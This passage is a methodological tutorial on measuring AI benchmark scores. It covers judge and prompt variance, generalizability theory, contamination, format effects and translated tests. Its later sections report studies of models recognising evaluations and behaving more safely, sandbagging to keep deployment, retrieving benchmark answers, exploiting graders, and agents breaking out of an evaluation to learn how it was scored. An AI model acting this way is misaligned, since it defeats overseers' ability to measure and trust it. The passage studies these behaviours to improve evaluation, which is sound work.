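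Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages and recommends the normal interval for tests with many questions. Bowyer and colleagues agree that the normal interval works for tests with thousands of questions. But the Wilson interval takes one line of code and has no disadvantage on large tests, so there is little reason to use the normal interval for a single score on questions marked right or wrong.

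### Generalizability theory

None of these intervals accounts for how the score might change with a different prompt or judge. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and three colleagues published in 1972, is a method for handling several sources of error at once. The evaluator first runs a pilot that crosses the sources, so that every item appears with every prompt and every judge, preferably more than once. The evaluator then estimates a variance component for each source from the results, and uses these components to predict the error of designs that nobody has run.

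Suppose a pilot has 100 items and five judges, who accept 75%, 77%, 81%, 83% and 84% of the replies. The variance of these five percentages is 15 squared percentage points, or 0.0015. Part of this variance is due to chance, because judges disagree about individual items. If those disagreements have a variance of 0.06 per item, they contribute 0.06/100 = 0.0006. The remaining 0.0009 is the judge variance, so judges typically differ from the average by about 3 percentage points.

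Suppose the evaluator also finds a prompt variance of 0.0004 and an item variance of 0.16. For N items, V prompts and M judges, the variance of the score is then

0.16/N + 0.0004/V + 0.0009/M

| Items | Prompts | Judges | Variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 1 | 0.0004 + 0.0004 + 0.0009 | 0.041 |
| 4,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.00004 + 0.0004 + 0.0009 | 0.037 |
| 400 | 4 | 3 | 0.0004 + 0.0001 + 0.0003 | 0.028 |
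| 4,000 | 4 | 3 | 0.00004 + 0.0001 + 0.0003 | 0.021 |

With 400 items, one prompt and one judge, the usual formula gives a standard error of 0.020, less than half the true value. Ten times as many items would reduce the usual figure to 0.006, but the true one only to 0.037. Even unlimited items would leave the true standard error at 0.036. Using four prompts and three judges reduces it much more. If the evaluator divides the 400 items evenly among the twelve combinations of prompt and judge, each item still needs only one reply and one rating.

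Repeating one setup is not enough to estimate how much of a score is noise. Kishore (2026) demonstrates this in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial for researchers who use language models to rate language learners' writing. Kishore simulated three models rating 120 written requests, with four prompts and five runs of each model-prompt combination. Repeated runs of the same model and prompt agreed very well (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.91 to 0.94). But when other prompts and models counted as acceptable alternatives, only 74% of the variance in single ratings reflected real differences between the requests (a generalizability coefficient of 0.74).

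| Prompts × models × runs | Ratings per request | Generalizability coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 1 × 1 × 5 | 5 | 0.78 |
| 4 × 1 × 1 | 4 | 0.84 |
| 2 × 2 × 1 | 4 | 0.88 |
| 4 × 3 × 1 | 12 | 0.93 |

These figures depend on variances that Kishore chose for the simulation, so they illustrate the method and don't describe any actual model. Estimates from a small pilot can also be very uncertain. With only three models in the simulation, the estimated variance between them was 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. Kishore recommends using six to ten prompt wordings, which are easy to add, and suggests limiting the claim to the chosen models if there are only a few.

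Giving a judge several items at once can introduce further error. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) models such ratings with an effect of the order within the batch, an effect of starting cold, and a shift shared by all items in the batch. Evaluators commonly shuffle the items and average the ratings, but with these effects the average can still misrepresent the judge's own preference. Collecting more ratings then makes the evaluator more confident in the wrong conclusion. Rating each item in a separate call avoids the problem.

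### Messing's total evaluation error

Messing applied generalizability theory to real evaluations. The statistical model treats each rating as a sum:

rating = overall mean + item + prompt + temperature + model + interactions between pairs of these + leftover error + noise between runs

Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the other. If one judge is stricter than the rest only about medical advice, that difference is part of the item-by-judge interaction.

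The first application used the safety benchmark AILuminate. Four chatbots each replied to 36 prompts. Messing dropped three refusals and had three judges rate the other 141 replies. About 94% of these replies were safe, so most of the variation came from a few borderline cases.

| Source | Share of the variance in the average score |
|---|---|
| Judge | 43.8% |
| Items within a hazard category | 20.8% |
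| Item-by-judge interaction | 16.7% |
| Prompt-by-judge interaction | 12.4% |
| Prompt wording alone | Under 0.5% |

Messing projected that going from one prompt and one judge to three of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight runs would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. The 43.8% is a rough estimate because it is based on only three judges. Still, the three judge-related shares add up to 73%, and that total stayed between 68% and 83% when Messing left out any one judge.

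MMLU gave the opposite result. It has an answer key and no judge, and differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance. Messing compared ways of using a fixed number of calls on a pool of 200 questions. Asking each question three times gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those from the recommended plan, which added questions first and then prompts. When more calls were available, the plan also had about half the error of using one prompt and as many questions as possible, but only because the 200 questions had run out. MMLU has thousands more, and an evaluator who could use them would have less need for extra prompts.

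Messing's Chatbot Arena data covered 4,676 matches, three judges and five prompt wordings. In samples of 2,000 matches, intervals from one judge and one prompt contained the overall average only 78% of the time. Intervals that included the variance between prompts and judges contained it at least 95% of the time. Averaging also raised agreement with human votes, from 67.0% to 72.5% when the judges scored each answer from 1 to 5, but only from 68.3% to 69.6% when they chose between the answers directly.

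Messing discloses that MLCommons, which publishes AILuminate, paid Messing's salary for this work. Messing also discloses financial interests in Nvidia, Alphabet, Microsoft and Taiwan Semiconductor, and has accepted a job at Google DeepMind. The advice to use several judges suits the first version of AILuminate, which used a panel, but later versions use a single evaluator that MLCommons trained. Agreement with human votes gives averaging some support that does not depend on Messing's statistical model.

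### When a new prompt is a new test

How much prompts affect scores depends on which prompts a researcher counts as versions of the same test. The effect is small in these results, but Messing cites a study in which formatting alone changed accuracy by up to 76 points, and another in which reordering the answer options moved models by up to eight places on an MMLU leaderboard.

In Messing's MMLU data, accuracy with four of the prompts ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%, and prompts accounted for 2.7% of the variance. If Messing had kept the fifth prompt, which did not ask for a letter, and marked its cut-off responses wrong, prompts would have accounted for 70% of the variance.

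Messing's rule is that different wordings must keep the same task or rubric, inserted content, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring method. The fifth prompt used a different answer format, so averaging it with the others would have mixed two tests, and the error bar would not have described either one.

An evaluator could misuse the same reasoning to discard any prompt that gives an inconvenient score. To prevent this, evaluators should write the rule before running the pilot, and report what happens when the excluded prompts are put back, as Messing did. Kishore suggests having two experts confirm that the wordings are equivalent before collecting data, but also warns against choosing wordings so similar that they hide real sensitivity. For some claims, the fifth prompt would belong in the test. For example, a company whose customers will type questions without asking for a letter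 needs to know how often they get a cut-off reply.

### The smallest difference a judged benchmark can detect

A judge's strictness matters to a company that has promised to keep unsafe replies below 3%, but much less to one choosing between two chatbots, unless the judge is stricter with one of them.

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, a paper from September 2026, studies this uneven strictness by making the system the thing that the scores are meant to distinguish. Messing's model doesn't include the interaction between the system and the judge. In Anand's notation, s stands for system, i for item, j for judge and e for noise between runs. With n_i items, n_j judges and n_r runs, the error variance of one system's score relative to the others is

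σ²_rel = σ²_si/n_i + σ²_sj/n_j + σ²_sij/(n_i × n_j) + σ²_e/(n_i × n_j × n_r)

and the smallest detectable difference between two systems is

1.96 × √(2σ²_rel)

The term σ²_sj describes how much judges favour particular systems across all items. It is divided by the number of judges but not by the number of items. A judge that favours chatbot A's style favours it equally on every item, so adding items only measures the preference more precisely. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found one such preference in each of four families of open models, where judges favoured answers from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. In 18.5% of comparisons, other panels chose a different winner than a panel balanced between families did.

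Anand collected about 350,000 ratings on a scale from 0 to 5, covering 42 systems (14 models with three prompt setups each), nine judges and items from several benchmarks. For MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks, the published results imply that σ²_si is about 0.286, σ²_sj is about 0.029, and the last two components together are about 0.385. With one run per judge, the formula gives the following differences.

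| Items | Judges | Ratings per system | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 30 | 0.63 points |
| 80 | 1 | 80 | 0.54 points |
| 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 0.47 points |
| 30 | 3 | 90 | 0.42 points |

Three judges rating 30 items can detect smaller differences than one judge rating 3,000. A true difference exactly at the detection threshold would reach significance only about half the time. For an 80% chance, the standard error has to be multiplied by 2.8 instead of 1.96, which raises the first figure to about 0.90 points.

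Anand also calculates the highest possible generalizability coefficient with one judge and unlimited items. It is σ²_s/(σ²_s + σ²_sj), where σ²_s is the variance between systems. Many researchers want a coefficient of at least 0.8.

| Items from | Ceiling with all nine judges | Ceiling with six current judges | Judges needed for 0.8 with 30 items (nine-judge and six-judge estimates) |
|---|---|---|---|
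| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25 and 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7 and 3 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2 and 1 |
| Anand's own selection | 0.746 | 0.929 | 2 and 1 |

The nine judges include a deliberately weak model, an outdated one, and a second copy of one judge from a different provider. Anand added these three to study how judges differ and treats the six current models as the main panel. With those six, one judge is enough in principle on three of the four item sets. Under the formula, there is a ceiling whenever judges favour some systems, but its height depends on the judges and the systems. When the systems are closely matched, σ²_s is smaller and so is the coefficient. Anand prefers the detectable difference because it doesn't contain σ²_s.

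Changing the question can help more than adding judges. On the same MT-Bench items, the benchmark's own template, which uses a scale from 1 to 10 and gives reference answers for some tasks, reduced the number of judges needed from 18 to 3. When Anand asked judges which of two replies was better, the ceiling rose to 0.986. Only 11 systems were tested, but even the lower end of the interval, 0.934, is above every ceiling for the scoring method with nine judges. In pairwise comparison, however, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its reply came first, so evaluators need to run each comparison in both orders. They also still need many items. With one judge, the smallest detectable difference in win rate was 19.1 points for 30 items and 10.1 points for 500.

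Stored responses can hide the noise between runs. In Anand's experiment, the service that passed requests to the models at first returned a stored copy of an earlier response for 99.8% of the repeated calls, which would have made the judges look perfectly consistent. Checking the identifier of each response reveals the problem.

### Dividing the work among a panel

Having every judge rate every reply multiplies the number of ratings needed. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) assigns judges in rotation instead. The first judge rates the first reply, the second judge the second, and so on, starting again after the last judge. Each judge rates the same number of replies, so differences in strictness cancel out in the average.

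They take the average of a fixed panel as the target. If an evaluator picks K judges at random from a panel of P and has them rate everything, the choice of judges adds

(σ²_judge / K) × (P − K)/(P − 1)

to the variance of the score. This is the full judge variance when K is 1, and zero when the evaluator uses the whole panel. Rotation also brings it to zero, or very close to it, with only one rating per reply.

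The saving allows the evaluator to collect more replies. Suppose there is money for five ratings per task and the panel has five judges. One option is to generate a single reply and have all five judges rate it. Another is to generate five replies and give each to a judge picked at random, and the third is to generate five replies and rotate the judges. For Qwen 2.5 7B on MT-Bench, the variance between replies was 0.266, between judges 0.947, and from all remaining sources 1.486. Leaving out differences between tasks, which are the same for all three options, the variance for each task is

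- one reply, five judges: (5 × 0.266 + 1.486)/5 = 0.56
- five replies, random judges: (0.266 + 0.947 + 1.486)/5 = 0.54
- five replies, judges in rotation: (0.266 + 1.486)/5 = 0.35

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on five models, which also served as the judges. Depending on the judge, any of three models could come first on MT-Bench. With five ratings per task, a single randomly chosen judge disagreed with the full panel about the best model 51% of the time. The figure was 33% for random assignment, 27% when all judges rated each reply, and 20% for rotation. On MindEval, a benchmark of mental health conversations, a single judge disagreed with the full panel 20% of the time, while the three panel methods always picked the full panel's winner.

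Rotation cancels only each judge's average strictness towards a model. If a judge is harsh on a few tasks, the effect remains as noise. If the tasks are sorted by subject, one judge might get all the hard ones, so the evaluator should shuffle the tasks first. Rotation doesn't remove a bias that all the judges share, because that bias is part of the panel's average. Removing it requires human ratings, as correcting a single judge's errors does.

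### Fixed or random

Zhu and colleagues can reduce the judge error to zero because they make no claim about judges outside the panel. Statisticians call this treating the judges as a fixed factor. A factor is random if its levels represent others that the evaluator could have used. In the earlier example with 400 items, four prompts and three judges, the choice between fixed and random changes the standard error even though the data stay the same.

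| What the claim covers | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Other items, prompts and judges of the same kinds | 0.028 |
| Other items and prompts, but only these three judges | 0.022 |
| Other items, but only these prompts and judges | 0.020 |

In Kishore's simulation, treating the three models as fixed raised the generalizability coefficient from 0.93 to 0.98. Kishore considers the higher figure legitimate if the researcher says that the scores describe the judgement of those three models rather than of capable models in general.

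Items should usually count as random, because people rarely care about a benchmark's particular questions. An exception would be a benchmark that covers a company's complete list of 200 actions its agent must never take. The formulas for random items assume a random sample, but most benchmark designers pick questions that are available or that models often get wrong. The standard error then estimates how much the score would vary with other questions chosen the same way, and it does not cover the gap between those questions and real use.

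The case for treating judges as random is weaker, since evaluators don't sample them from a population but choose a few well-known models, several of which may come from the same developer. Messing treats judges as fixed in the statistical model because evaluators choose them deliberately, but adds the variance between judges to the projected error so that the interval also covers other judges. Messing accepts that this makes the interval too wide for a fixed panel.

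To decide whether to treat the judge as fixed or random, an evaluator can reasonably ask whether they would accept the result if someone repeated the study with a different judge. A team that compares weekly versions of its own chatbot with the same judge can treat the judge as fixed and name its exact version. A developer that publishes a safety score should treat the judge as random, because readers will assume the score describes the chatbot and not one judge's opinion of it. The first team may also have to reconsider treating the judge as fixed if the provider withdraws it, because new versions can be much stricter than old ones.

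## Finding influences on the score other than the intended ability

With enough items, prompts and judges, an evaluator can produce a score that hardly changes across repeated evaluations. But the score may still depend on something other than the construct, such as whether the model saw the questions in training. Score differences from such a source are called construct-irrelevant variance.

An evaluator can test for a suspected influence by changing it while keeping the ability that the task requires the same, and checking whether the score changes. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) does this for an automatic system that scores written answers. The researchers altered copies of 545 answers by adding meaningless text or varying the spelling, vocabulary and sentence structure, then compared each copy's score with the original's. They also generated off-topic answers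 to check that the score responds to a change that should matter. Whether a change should matter depends on the construct. For example, a spelling mistake should affect a mark for writing but not one for science.

### Contamination

A model can answer a question from memory if the question, or something close to it, was in its training data. Researchers call this contamination. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) distinguishes contamination from tuning a model to a benchmark, for example by training it on similar questions that the developer made up. Tuning can also raise a score by more than it improves the ability, even though the model has not seen the test items.

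Developers often delete exact copies of test questions from their training data, but *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that paraphrases, pieces of solutions, online discussions and synthetic data can remain. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) counts at least five kinds of contamination and concludes that a private test set addresses one of them. Models with web access can also come across answers during the test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a web-search benchmark and obtained its answers.

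The most direct evidence of contamination is a model writing out test items that were not in its prompt. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested four base models by giving them a few solved examples and a test question, then letting them keep writing after their answer. Ignoring differences in capitalization and spacing, it counted another item as leaked only if the model reproduced the complete question and its reference answer. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3%, including a typo in one of the problems.

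The researchers then recalculated each score, counting every leaked item as wrong. ERNIE's average across the 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among the four models. The final column below is calculated from the other figures.

| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | Items leaked | Original score | Score with leaked items marked wrong | Accuracy on the other items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
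| HumanEval | 96.3% | 100% | 3.7% | 100% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 85.4% | 98.6% | 14.2% | 97% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 80.1% | 91.2% | 17.2% | 86% |

The adjusted scores assume that ERNIE would have failed every leaked item without having seen it. That is unlikely, since it answered 86% of the other GSM8K items correctly, compared with 92% of the leaked ones. If the other items are a fair comparison, leakage added about 5 points to its GSM8K score rather than 74. The comparison may not be fair, because a model can remember an item without reproducing it word for word in this test. The experiment proves that ERNIE had seen the leaked items, but not how much that raised its score.

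OpenAI found similar evidence on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of software bugs. It had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns, and all three reproduced parts of some task descriptions or fixes. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the description and the exact lines that the fix changed.

An evaluator can alter a benchmark's items to see how much a score depends on familiarity with them. MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, and updates the tests to match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% on the original versions to 68.0% on the altered ones, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from 75.8% to 62.5%. These drops could come from contamination, tuning to the benchmark, or alterations that made the tasks harder. Testing a model that had never seen the originals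 would show how much harder the new versions are.

The same researchers looked for signs that models knew the rules of hidden tests. An automatic judge found that Kimi K3.1 Pro stated such rules without being told them while working on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. One task was to write a four-part harmony in the style of Bach. When asked to list its instructions, the model gave the vocal ranges that the hidden tests checked. Those ranges are common in music textbooks, so the model may have guessed them. Guessing is a weaker explanation for a result that Schaeffer and Räuker reported earlier in 2026, in which the model kept following a hidden rule after they had edited the task to contradict it.

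Comparing existing items statistically gives weaker evidence than altering them. *BenchMarker* (2026) finds that contaminated multiple-choice questions are generally easier for models than uncontaminated ones. But this may be partly because people copy easy questions more often, and on AQUA, a set of algebra problems, the contaminated questions were slightly harder.

### Interpreting a gap between old and new items

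Suppose a model scores 82% on 500 public items and 74% on 500 new ones that experts wrote to match them. The standard error of the gap is

√(0.82 × 0.18/500 + 0.74 × 0.26/500) = 0.026

so the 95% interval for the 8-point gap runs from 2.9 to 13.1 points. With only 200 items in each set it would run from −0.1 to 16.1, and chance alone could explain the gap. If the new items are rewritten versions of the public ones, the evaluator can compare them in pairs, which usually gives a narrower interval.

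If contamination were the only cause, and the model always answered correctly from memory, it would have to remember about 31% of the public items (0.08/0.26). Several other causes could produce the same gap:

- The new items may be harder, even if their authors tried to match them.
- The new answer key may contain more mistakes. Wrong keys on 5% of the new items would cost this model about 4 points.
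- The new items may ask about events after the model's training ended.
- The developer may have tuned the model to the style of the public items without using the items themselves.

An older model, trained before the public items came out, can help measure the difference in difficulty. If it scores 61% on the public items and 56% on the new ones, difficulty might account for 5 points of the 8-point gap. If the two models' results on the same items have a correlation of 0.5, the interval for the remaining 3 points runs from about −3 to 9. The subtraction is rough, because a rise in difficulty that lowers a score of 61% by 5 points would probably lower a score of 82% by only about 3. Contamination may still have raised the score, but the evaluator could not report that it had.

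A small gap doesn't rule out contamination either. If whoever wrote the new items borrowed from familiar problems, the model may have seen close copies of both sets.

### Skills that the task requires by accident

An arithmetic test might ask how many runs a cricket team needs per over. A model that can divide but doesn't know that an over has six balls will fail. The evaluator can add this fact to the prompt and see whether the score rises. If it does, background knowledge was part of what the item measured, unless the added sentence also hinted at the method. A comparison prompt with a true but irrelevant fact about cricket would help rule out the effect of added text.

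Answer formats can have a similar effect. A model may lose points because it can't follow the required format, or because the program that reads its answers fails to recognise a correct one. The checklist for benchmark designers in *Measuring what Matters* includes assessing both problems. An evaluator can ask the same questions with a looser format and have a person read a sample of the rejected answers. Replacing multiple-choice options with a blank space is a bigger change, because producing an answer can be harder than recognising one.

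Multiple-choice scores can also depend on how the options are labelled. *ABCD* (2026) tested a protocol designed to reduce this effect, and the variance in accuracy across permutations fell to about a third on average. For Qwen3 14B, however, the variance almost disappeared on one benchmark but roughly tripled on three others. An evaluator should therefore check that a new format helps with the models under test.

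A benchmark can also mix several abilities that its designers did intend to test. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) examines whether MMLU's overall score combines recalling facts with reasoning. For each of two groups of items, it models what makes an item difficult. If different features predict difficulty in each group, two language models with the same total may have different strengths. This method finds only associations, so an evaluator would still have to alter a feature to show that it causes difficulty.

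### Translated questions

Evaluators often test models in other languages with translated English benchmarks. A score on MMLU in Swedish depends on knowledge of the subjects and on understanding Swedish, but very little on knowledge of Sweden. In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) compared 29 models on seven pairs of tests in Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Estonian and Lithuanian to examine whether translated MMLU scores can substitute for scores on tests originally written in those languages.

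Strong models tend to do well on every test, so similar rankings would not show that a translated test is a good substitute. Thellmann and colleagues therefore predicted each native score from a model's size and its result on a reading test in the same language, then checked how much adding the translated MMLU score improved the prediction. The table reports ranking agreement as Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

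| Native test | Ranking agreement | Extra variance explained | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish entrance and licensing exams | 0.89 | 12.8% | Robust |
| Norwegian broadcaster's quiz | 0.85 | 4.1% | Robust |
| Danish citizenship and residence tests | 0.82 | 0.9% | Marginal |
| Facts about Sweden | 0.51 | 3.5% | Not significant |

Of the seven pairs, four gave robust evidence, two were marginal and one showed no significant improvement. The translated test was most useful where its subjects overlapped with those of the native test. Local content alone doesn't explain the pattern, because the Norwegian quiz covers Norwegian culture and geography but still gave a robust result.

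The result for facts about Sweden may be weak because the questions are about Swedish people and events, or because they are the only ones without multiple-choice options. Thellmann and colleagues say they can't separate these effects. With only 29 models, the absence of a significant result doesn't prove that the translated score is useless. DeepL produced all the translations, so the study can't show whether better translations would help.

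An evaluator could separate the effect of language from that of locality by asking both general and local questions in both languages. The results might look like this, with invented numbers.

| | Asked in English | Asked in Swedish |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 84% | 80% |
| Knowledge of Sweden | 66% | 62% |

This model scores 4 points lower on both kinds of question when asked in Swedish, so most of its difficulty with Swedish facts isn't due to the language. The 18-point gap between the rows could reflect a lack of local knowledge, or the questions about Swedish facts could be harder. Swedish people's scores on both sets would help show which explanation is right.

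### Tools, effort and scaffolding

Elicitation means trying to get a model's best performance, such as by giving it tools, more time to reason, or a scaffold (software that lets it take actions and see their results). A capable model can score poorly because its scaffold is weak. Evaluators can check for this by running the same model on the same tasks with a different setup.

More effort doesn't always produce a higher score. It helped Fable 5 judge the research proposals in *TASTE*, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 reports that the model did best on Vending-Bench at the "high" effort setting, not the maximum. An evaluator who wants to know what a model can do therefore has to try several settings. Even the best result is only a lower bound on the model's ability, because a better scaffold might raise it. Web access may also raise the score by making it easier to find answers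 online.

Leaderboards often compare combinations of models and scaffolds. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of how well agents speed up software, ran some OpenAI models in the Codex scaffold and all other models in Claude Code. A difference in score between one of these OpenAI models and a Claude model could come from the model or the scaffold. Running each model in both scaffolds would help separate the two effects, though a developer may have trained its model to work with a particular scaffold.

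Safeguards can also affect a score. Safety classifiers stopped Claude Opus 5.5 on 3 of the 32 tasks, which the benchmark counts as failures. The model scored 65.6% on the other 29 tasks, so if each failure scores zero, its average over all 32 is about 59.5%. The lower figure is more useful to a customer who will use the model with its classifiers, while the higher one is closer to the ability of the model itself. Anthropic handles this by choosing which configuration to test, and its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share the same weights but have different safeguards, names the configuration evaluated in each section.

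Readers often can't tell how hard an evaluator tried to elicit a model's best performance. *Benchmark Contamination* found that only 13% of the documents it examined reported an elicitation budget. Its coders often disagreed about whether a question even applied to a document, so the exact percentage is uncertain.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. If a model behaves more carefully when it recognises a test, its safety score will be better than its behaviour in ordinary use. Let u be the rate of harmful behaviour when the model doesn't recognise a test, v the rate when it does, and a the share of test cases it recognises:

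measured rate = (1 − a)u + av

If u is 10%, v is 2% and a is 60%, the evaluator would measure 5.2%. If the model never mistakes real use for a test, the rate among users is 10%.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well models can distinguish tests from real use. They showed 12 models transcripts from a collection of 413 evaluations and 333 real uses, and asked each model up to five questions about where a transcript came from. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real use. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Needham and colleagues (2025) reported values up to 0.83, but they used different transcripts and questions, so comparing the two results can't show whether models have improved.

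The newest model in each commercial family scored highest, but the scores also depend on the method. Using the same questions for every model lowered some scores by up to 0.08. The identity of the model that wrote the real-use transcripts accounted for 11% of the variation in how test-like they appeared. Asking about tests may also prompt a model to notice things it would otherwise ignore, and the model might not answer honestly. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) examines whether 37 open models show genuine awareness or only respond to the format of a test.

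A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour, so researchers have to change what the model believes about the situation to find out whether recognition has an effect. In experiments described in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, removing a model's reasoning about being tested made covert behaviour more common, and inserting such reasoning made it less common. This is evidence that awareness made the model look safer. The size of the effect is uncertain because the edits may not have changed everything the model had inferred.

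peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried a simpler change: adding one line to say that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 then took a forbidden shortcut in 7% of runs instead of 34%. For Fable 5.1, the rate only fell from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a few days' work on one artificial environment, and peralice calls it tentative.

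In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a bias in the other direction. All six models they studied made worse decisions in safety evaluations than in similar situations in real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose of the evaluation substantially improved its performance, and telling it a wrong purpose made it worse. A model might, for example, think that a test is about finishing the job and ignore a warning that the evaluator wanted it to notice.

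These findings may be compatible. peralice added a line that identified the task as a benchmark and described what it measured, so the model may have responded to the stated purpose. An experiment that put the two pieces of information in separate lines could test this. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) also argues that different kinds of awareness affect behaviour differently, so a single overall rate can mislead.

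Evaluation awareness can lower a capability score if a model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. On a test of dangerous abilities, sandbagging also makes the model look safer. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, Apollo Research saw Meta's Muse Spark sandbag to avoid losing its deployment. In its system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that its monitoring found no cases of sandbagging.

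Developers have begun to report how often evaluation awareness occurs. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being evaluated significantly more often than earlier models. For Mythos 5.2, the company used signals from inside the model to judge whether awareness had shaped one of the model's choices. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that this happened in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1, but objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how the choices changed. Without that estimate, a reader can't tell whether the safety results are too favourable or too harsh.

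One remedy is to make tests more realistic. In *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, OpenAI has the new model continue real conversations with identifying details removed. This removes many signs of an artificial test, but perhaps not all. Li and colleagues had models rewrite up to the last nine messages of real conversations, and how test-like the rewritten conversations appeared still depended on which model had written the original messages.

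### Passing the grader without doing the task

Capable agents sometimes satisfy the grader without doing the work, for example by looking up a known solution. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, an article from the coding company Cursor, Jain reports that an auditing agent reviewed Claude Opus 4.8's successes on SWE-bench Pro and found that the model had retrieved the fix in 63% of them instead of working it out. The model's score fell sharply when Cursor restricted access to the internet and the project's history. Part of that fall may reflect the loss of legitimate help, because programmers also use these resources in ordinary work.

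Exploiting a grader raises capability scores, since it turns failures into passes. Suppose two models can each solve 60% of a set of programming tasks, and the second also exploits the grader on a quarter of the rest. The second model scores 70% and appears to be the better programmer. The bias may grow as models improve, because finding a weakness in a grader takes skill. In August 2026 METR, an independent evaluator, found that agents that broke out of an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation seemed mainly to be looking for information about how it was scored.

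Evaluators can check a sample of passes by hand, or fix a known weakness and run the test again. They can also measure how often agents exploit test cases, as *IMPOSSIBLEBENCH* does. If a task has no honest solution, any pass shows that the agent exploited the grader.

A model may recognise a trap set to catch cheating and behave well only there. On a benchmark of such traps, peralice found that Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. But Fable 5.2 exploited a known flaw in the grader of an ordinary coding task, and peralice's impression is that the two models exploit weak graders about equally often.

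## Testing whether scores track the intended ability

An evaluator can only rule out influences on a score that someone has thought of, but correlations between tests can reveal others. If two tests measure the same ability, models that do well on one should do well on the other, and scores on either test should correlate less strongly with scores on a test of something else.

### Two abilities in two formats

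Campbell and Fiske designed the multitrait-multimethod table to check both predictions at once. Suppose an evaluator tests 60 models on mathematics and history, using a multiple-choice test and a free-response test for each subject. The table uses invented numbers to show the correlations between the four sets of scores, with each test's reliability in brackets.

| | Maths, multiple choice | History, multiple choice | Maths, free response | History, free response |
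|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, multiple choice | (0.90) | | | |
| History, multiple choice | 0.55 | (0.90) | | |
| Maths, free response | 0.70 | 0.35 | (0.90) | |
| History, free response | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.55 | (0.90) |

The two maths tests should correlate strongly despite their different formats, and so should the two history tests. Both correlations are 0.70, which is convergent evidence. They are also higher than any correlation between a maths test and a history test, which is discriminant evidence. But maths and history tests correlate at 0.55 when they share a format and only 0.35 when they don't, so some models must be better than others at a particular format.

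These numbers come from a simple model in which ability accounts for 70% of the variance in scores, skill with the format for 20% and random error for 10%. The two abilities correlate at 0.5, and format skills are unrelated to ability and to each other. The next table shows the results when format accounts for 50% of the variance and ability for 40%.

| Pair of tests | Weak format effect | Strong format effect |
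|---|---|---|
| Same ability, different format | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Different ability, same format | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Different ability, different format | 0.35 | 0.20 |

With the strong effect, a multiple-choice maths test correlates more strongly with a multiple-choice history test than with another maths test. An evaluator who used only multiple choice would see the correlation of 0.70 between maths and history and might conclude that they are nearly the same ability in language models.

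Thellmann and colleagues could not tell whether their questions about Sweden behaved differently because of the subject or because they had no answer options. Asking local and general questions both with and without answer options would separate the two explanations, but it would take many models. Even with 60, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.55 runs from 0.34 to 0.71.

### Correcting a correlation for noise

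Random error weakens correlations. If two tests have independent errors, then

observed r = true r × √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

Suppose two reasoning tests measure abilities that correlate at 0.9, and the tests have reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.8. Measurement error will lower the observed correlation to 0.9 × √(0.7 × 0.8), or about 0.67. An evaluator who doesn't correct for this error might conclude that the tests measure rather different things. Dividing 0.67 by √(0.7 × 0.8) recovers the 0.9.

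The correction depends on accurate reliability estimates. If the evaluator estimated the reliabilities by rerunning the same items with the same prompt, both might come out at 0.95, and the corrected correlation would be only 0.71. If the estimates were too low, say 0.5 and 0.6, the corrected correlation would be 1.2, which is impossible. The correction also does not remove format effects, because they are not random. In the example with strong format effects, it raises the correlation between the two maths tests only from 0.40 to 0.44, even though both measure the same ability.

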